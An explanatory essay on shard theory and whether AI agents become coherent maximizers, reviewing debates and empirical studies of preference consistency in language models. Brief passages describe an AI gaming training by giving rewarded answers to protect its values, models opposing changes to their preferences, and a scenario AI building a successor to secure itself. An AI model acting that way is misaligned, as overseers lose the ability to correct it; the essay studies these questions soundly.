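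He also distinguished Soares's example of a shard for mocking outsiders from ordinary competition for resources. The mocking shard directly opposes shards for kindness or empathy, and may lose to them if they are more active during reflection. A shard for making staples and a shard for making diamonds only compete for some of the same materials and energy. Both could gain from specialization, for instance if one kind of comet is better for staples and another for diamonds.

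This is a good answer if the diamond-shard is strong, is active when the AI chooses its function, and still recognizes diamonds. It helps less with the bomb example, where concern for other people is too weak in the abstract case to bid effectively. Turner raises a related problem among the open questions in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. If an AI believes it is a robot and then learns it is running across a server farm, it isn't obvious that its desire to be near diamonds will still activate properly.

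A commenter on the exchange expected only one or a few shards to survive, those most closely tied to the AI's reflective thinking. A shard for doing science or seeking power might be among them, because the planning that leads to reflection would already rely on it. The commenter compared the rest to an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in view. You can have that urge without believing that eating ice cream is valuable in itself, and on reflection you might plan around the urge, as the person who hides her Oreos does. The commenter worried that an AI's safety-related shards would be urges of this kind.

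Someone else replied that reflection is a context like any other, so trainers could make the AI reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. How much the diamond-shard would activate during reflection after training only on mazes is an empirical question. But Turner relies on early rewards to shape the AI because at that stage it doesn't know about the training process and can't game it. An AI that reflects on its own values may well know about it, and could give the rewarded answer to protect whatever values it already has.

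The contest between shards might also be mostly decided before the AI starts to reflect. A common thesis in shard theory is that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will gain influence at the expense of shards that merely react. For example, a health-shard can steer someone away from the candy store, so that her candy-shard never activates. The candy-shard then gets no more reinforcement, while the health-shard continues to get it. This requires no agreement between the shards, and the candy-shard may have little influence left by the time they reach one.

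When asked what would stop an AI's other shards from eliminating the human-friendly ones, one proponent answered that only the human-friendly shards' own success in the struggle would. The proponent was somewhat reassured that people keep many values instead of collapsing onto one. But people can't edit their own minds very well, and the proponent conceded that a greater ability to do so might change the result, but guessed that it wouldn't.

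### Coherence without a negotiation

A handshake seems to require fairly sophisticated shards. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, which would make them too simple to negotiate. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He wanted an account of the gradual steps from simple heuristics to subagents that pursue goals. Another critic said that the theory begins with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with rational negotiators, without explaining how one develops into the other.

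Turner denied that he had ignored the question, and pointed to the diamond story and his exchange with Dai, but he agreed that there was a substantial gap. He had been trying to write pseudocode for how a shard agent plans reflectively, but said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. This leaves the handshake without a mechanism for the step it most depends on.

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) proposes another route to coherence that doesn't need an exploiter or a negotiation. He defines value systematization as the process by which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to science, where general relativity made Newtonian mechanics a special case. His clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare.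 The agent has to trade off simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

This could happen to an AI without deliberate choice, because training tends to favor simple solutions that generalize well. The AI could also reason its way to simpler values. Ngo imagines one that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, and comes to see them all as ways of gaining power over the world. Another might combine human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence toward agents in general. The same process could therefore lead to very different values, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which.

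Systematization can also leave a shard much worse off, which a Pareto improvement would not. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He says negotiations between shards could similarly produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, so he is skeptical when people cite shards as evidence that AI risk is very unlikely.

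A commenter doubted that an agent would replace its values with a simpler principle. If you value three things and discover a simpler principle behind them, you can use the principle as a shortcut and still care about the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with a rule against lying may have no settled view of what counts as a lie, or of what to do when honesty conflicts with another value, and a broader principle can settle both questions. Another commenter pointed out that people could instead deal with such conflicts by adding exceptions to their rules, much as chess experts learn more and more precisely which rule applies where. This would reduce the conflicts without making the agent's values simpler.

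People also often act on whichever value feels stronger at the moment, which is roughly how a shard agent starts out. Ngo notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. He calls his account speculative and thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so less need for simplicity.

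## Why the process might stop short, and what trained systems show

DragonGod argues that an agent might refuse to adopt a shared utility function, even if its shards would gain from one, because it likes its values as they are. Pope argues that working out the right function might take more computation than the agent has available.

### The pill

After writing *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod asked readers whether they would take a pill that made them an expected-utility maximizer. DragonGod emphatically wouldn't, because people value many things in complicated ways, and a change that left out even a few of them could ruin the result. DragonGod concludes that an agent with contextual values would also refuse, because becoming strongly coherent would destroy most of what it cares about. It might refuse to build a maximizer for the same reason.

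The argument is only about strong coherence. DragonGod accepts that intelligent agents avoid strictly dominated strategies, but thinks they do so while keeping their existing values. The person with the $500 claim does both if she refuses the trader's swaps.

The harm from taking the pill would depend on the utility function. Almost anyone should refuse to become a maximizer of one simple thing. An agent would lose much less by adopting the kind of function Dai suggested, which fully represents every shard. DragonGod doubts that such a function exists, because a shard's weight depends on the context and even unlimited reflection wouldn't produce a fixed one. But an agent may not want all its weights to vary. The person who hides her Oreos would rather not care more about cookies whenever she sees one. She may be glad that she is playful with friends and serious at funerals, but a utility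 function can allow for that if its outcomes include the setting.

A commenter replied that coherence could spread without the whole agent ever choosing it. If some parts of a mind cooperate toward a steady purpose while the others work against one another, the cooperating parts will get their way more often, so a small coherent coalition can take over. The commenter thought this had partly happened in humans, who seem to have a conscious outer loop with some power over their shards, but admitted this wasn't a precise empirical argument. DragonGod found it unrealistic that a group of shards would steer consistently toward one fixed goal. Still, if a coalition can take over, it doesn't matter much whether the agent as a whole would have accepted the pill.

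The same commenter asked about smaller pills. DragonGod wouldn't take one just to become more coherent, but would take one to weaken a sex drive that gets in the way of values DragonGod endorses more. The commenter pointed out that this pill would also make DragonGod more coherent. If most value-changing pills that people would welcome increase coherence, a long series of them could lead to the state DragonGod refuses to enter in one step.

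This is a good reply, but the series has the same structure as a money pump. Each pill changes the agent that judges the next one, so the agent can accept every step even if the original agent would reject the result. An agent with foresight could stop early for that reason. The series might also end before the agent has a utility function, because the pills would remove only the conflicts it minds.

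A shard-based agent could also build a maximizer without becoming one. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting heuristics and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It puts off the question and designs a successor with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Humans then have to deal with that successor, even though Agent-4's own values remain messy.

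### The cost of a complete agreement

On AXRP, Pope said he used to expect shards to make every beneficial trade with each other and sign every beneficial insurance contract. He now thinks this would take far too much work. Since shards are active only in some contexts, the agent would have to predict which contexts it will meet, find out what each shard would want in them, and decide how much weight to give each one. If it predicted the wrong contexts, it would get the weights wrong too. He thinks the number of possible inputs is probably exponentially large.

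If a context consists of n features, each either on or off, there are 2^n possible contexts. Ten features give 1,024 contexts, and 30 give about a billion. With 100 features, an agent that checked a billion contexts per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

But an agent may not need to check every context. If each feature only adds to or subtracts from a shard's strength, about 1,000 numbers can describe how 10 shards respond to 100 features. The agent could also sample 10,000 contexts at random from those it expects to meet, which is usually enough to estimate how often a shard will be active to within one percentage point, however many contexts there are. And some repairs need very little computation. For example, Alice could have kept her three apples by sticking to one exchange rate between apples and oranges.

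These shortcuts work badly when features interact in complicated ways, and a sample will miss rare contexts. This usually does little harm, which is why Turner expects coherence mainly in familiar situations. It could do a lot of harm if a trader can choose the context, because he can look for the rare ones in which the agent's preferences are inconsistent. So Pope's argument gives a good reason to doubt that an agent would ever become impossible to exploit, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would become coherent in most of what it does.

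His other objection is that learned evaluators fail when something maximizes their scores. He describes a classifier trained on only 200 examples to recognize positive sentiment in a language model's internal states. It can nudge the model toward cheerful text, but searching every possible internal state for the highest score would probably turn up nonsense. Pope thinks the evaluators in human brains are similar. They shape people's thoughts, but people don't want to maximize their scores. For example, few would agree to brain surgery that left them convinced that everything was going well.

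Filan wasn't sure that this rules out a maximizer, because simple influences can combine in complicated ways and some of them shape how the agent thinks. He could imagine them producing an agent that keeps careful track of its expected gold coins and never wastes any. Pope answered that he saw no reason for reflection to produce such a simple goal, since nobody wants to turn the whole planet into money. A utility function that reproduced a person's behavior would have to be extremely complicated. That seems right, but strong coherence doesn't require a simple function, so Filan's agent could still maximize something complicated.

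### Consistent answers

Most studies of coherence in language models test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and a few test how the model acts. The critics' last three premises are that a capable agent notices its losses, can change how it makes decisions, and would choose to adopt a utility function. Only evidence about how systems modify themselves bears directly on these premises.

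The best-known evidence for coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires.

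The same study found a pattern that fits the critics' prediction less well. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after a delay of up to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and it fitted better as models got larger. This kind of discounting produces reversals like that of the person with the $500 claim. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1 for each month of delay:

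| When it chooses | Value of $1,000 in month 12 | Value of $1,080 in month 13 | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | $455 | $470 | Wait |
| Month 12 | $1,000 | $982 | Take the $1,000 |

A model could therefore rank outcomes with almost no cycles and still have preferences that change as time passes.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistency as noise around one set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open models. They asked each model to compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks, two factual and two subjective, and varied the wording and order. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, then it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.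 The models broke this rule too often for one ranking plus independent noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

They propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B a third of the time each. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time, which is a cycle. In many cases, a mixture of this kind predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the models, where 1 means that a single ranking is enough:

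| Model | Whom to sacrifice in a car accident | Which joke is funnier | Which city has more people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

This looks a lot like a set of shards, but the match is loose. The inconsistency remains when the prompt stays the same, so a change in external context can't be activating one ranking or another. GPT-OSS also seems to use two rankings for city populations, where values shouldn't matter. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

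Other tests of transitivity give mixed results. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions tuned for chat or instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when models judged answers to questions, 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

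### When the context changes

A shard agent could have a consistent ranking in every context and still lose money when the context changes. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Sparks of Rationality*. They found that models comply more often with the four expected-utility axioms when they think before answering. When thinking, a small Qwen3 model almost always chose a gamble over a sure payment if the gamble was worth more on average. But when the researchers prompted it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. When prompted to feel anger, it accepted more gambles, including some that were worth less than the sure payment.

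These prompts lowered the model's compliance with the axioms only modestly, so its preferences were fairly coherent within each mood, but they differed greatly between moods. A trader who could set its mood might sell it a gamble while it was angry and buy the gamble back for less while it was afraid.

Several other studies have found that details that shouldn't matter can change a model's choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models prefer equal splits when dividing money, but that hiding the social context moves them toward maximizing their payoff. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes coherence about economic content, which the models have, from indifference to irrelevant features of the menu, which they may lack. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models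 often give rational answers about beliefs, but their preferences become more human-like, including in tasks designed to reveal human biases.

There is also direct evidence of exploitation. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built money pumps and Dutch books against language models in 2025. Dutch books are sets of bets that guarantee the bettor a loss. For example, someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and no rain has a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the models' incoherence ten times worse.

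*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* goes further, arguing that any next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences and so be vulnerable to money pumps. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish how large the losses would be, and the critics have conceded that no real agent is perfectly coherent.

Andrews proposes using the size of the guaranteed loss as a training penalty, which could make a model more coherent without the model having to detect its losses or modify itself. The penalty wouldn't determine which goals the model ends up with, since many utility functions are equally coherent. Andrews also suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and requiring consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. A model trained this way could remain quite shard-like.

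### Consistent action

Consistent answers matter less if a model doesn't act on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to testing action than these hypothetical questions do, because the models had to decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success.

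Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer tasks. They separated a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01 has an error of 0.10 and an error-incoherence of 10%. If better training reduces the squared bias to 0.001 and the variance to 0.009, the error falls to 0.01 but the error-incoherence rises to 90%.

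The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, safety questions and software tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or actions. Because harder questions tend to take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, but about as accurate as the shorter ones. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

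RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this is weak evidence about goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a model would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiment on reasoning length doesn't settle whether the paper's conclusion is right.

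RobertM is right about what the measure leaves out, because a model with one fixed goal can make random mistakes and a model with many shards can make the same choice every time it sees the same prompt. Still, the study suggests that consistency over a long task doesn't come automatically with capability, at least in models from 2025. It also suggests averaging several answers to the same question as a partial remedy. With o4-mini, this reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt.

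A 2023 result from Sohl-Dickstein is now mainly of historical interest. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings measure opinions, and people may have confused coherence with having simple goals.

The other result comes from a study by Turner and colleagues of a small network that had learned to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network headed for the cheese if it was nearby and for the upper right corner if it wasn't. Pope sees these as two context-activated influences, as shard theory would predict. The network's actions fit the theory well, but they don't show what a system that could reflect on the two influences would do with them.

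### Would a model change its own values?

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on how models regard changes to their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This could support either side of the dispute, because an agent that wants to keep its values has a reason to protect them from outside interference, but also a reason to refuse DragonGod's pill. The researchers asked about reversals, though, and a model might welcome a change that only removed a conflict.

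Pope tried something similar informally. He told OpenAI models about a button that would make them hate humans, then argued that they should press it because they would be glad they had pressed it once they hated humans. An early model, text-davinci-001, accepted the argument when he framed it positively. A later one, text-davinci-003, refused but couldn't explain what was wrong, and GPT-4 recognized that the argument relied on confusing its current preferences with its future ones. A self-modifying agent would need this kind of judgment, but the button was imaginary and the models only had to answer a question.

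None of these studies let a model rewrite how it makes decisions and then checked whether it became more coherent. In a direct test, an agent would suffer real losses from its own inconsistency and could respond in several ways, such as avoiding the trader, adopting a narrow rule or committing to a utility function.

### Agents that reason in text

Shard theory predates the routine use of long written chains of reasoning by models, but it can accommodate them because a context includes thoughts as well as perceptions. Each sentence a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a remark about fairness could activate influences that the original question didn't. Tak and colleagues found that thinking made models more rational but also more sensitive to emotional prompts, as you would expect if reasoning can both resolve conflicts and activate new influences.

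A model's individual runs may also be more coherent than the model as a whole. A complicated task requires an agent to keep working toward the same end, whatever else it might want. Training on longer tasks could therefore make each run very coherent while the model still pursues different ends under different instructions. In one online discussion of this point, a commenter argued that models show little interest in anything beyond their current instructions and don't try to get more tasks. Another replied that experiments with o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found preferences that instruction-following couldn't explain.

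Written reasoning should also make the critics' third and fourth premises easier to satisfy. An agent that can read a record of its trades is more likely to notice that it went from A to B and back at a loss. If it can save notes for later runs, it can change its policy while its weights stay the same. Assistant-Bot could write down the most it will pay for a gym membership and check the note before each upgrade, which would stop the losses without giving it a utility function.

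One answer to the question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* is that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but more intelligence and reflection will probably turn them into maximizers. The asker was unsure whether this is an objection, since shard theorists already expect agentic shards to gain power over the others. If shard theory is only meant to describe an intermediate stage, its proponents and critics could agree about today's models and still expect very different things from later ones.
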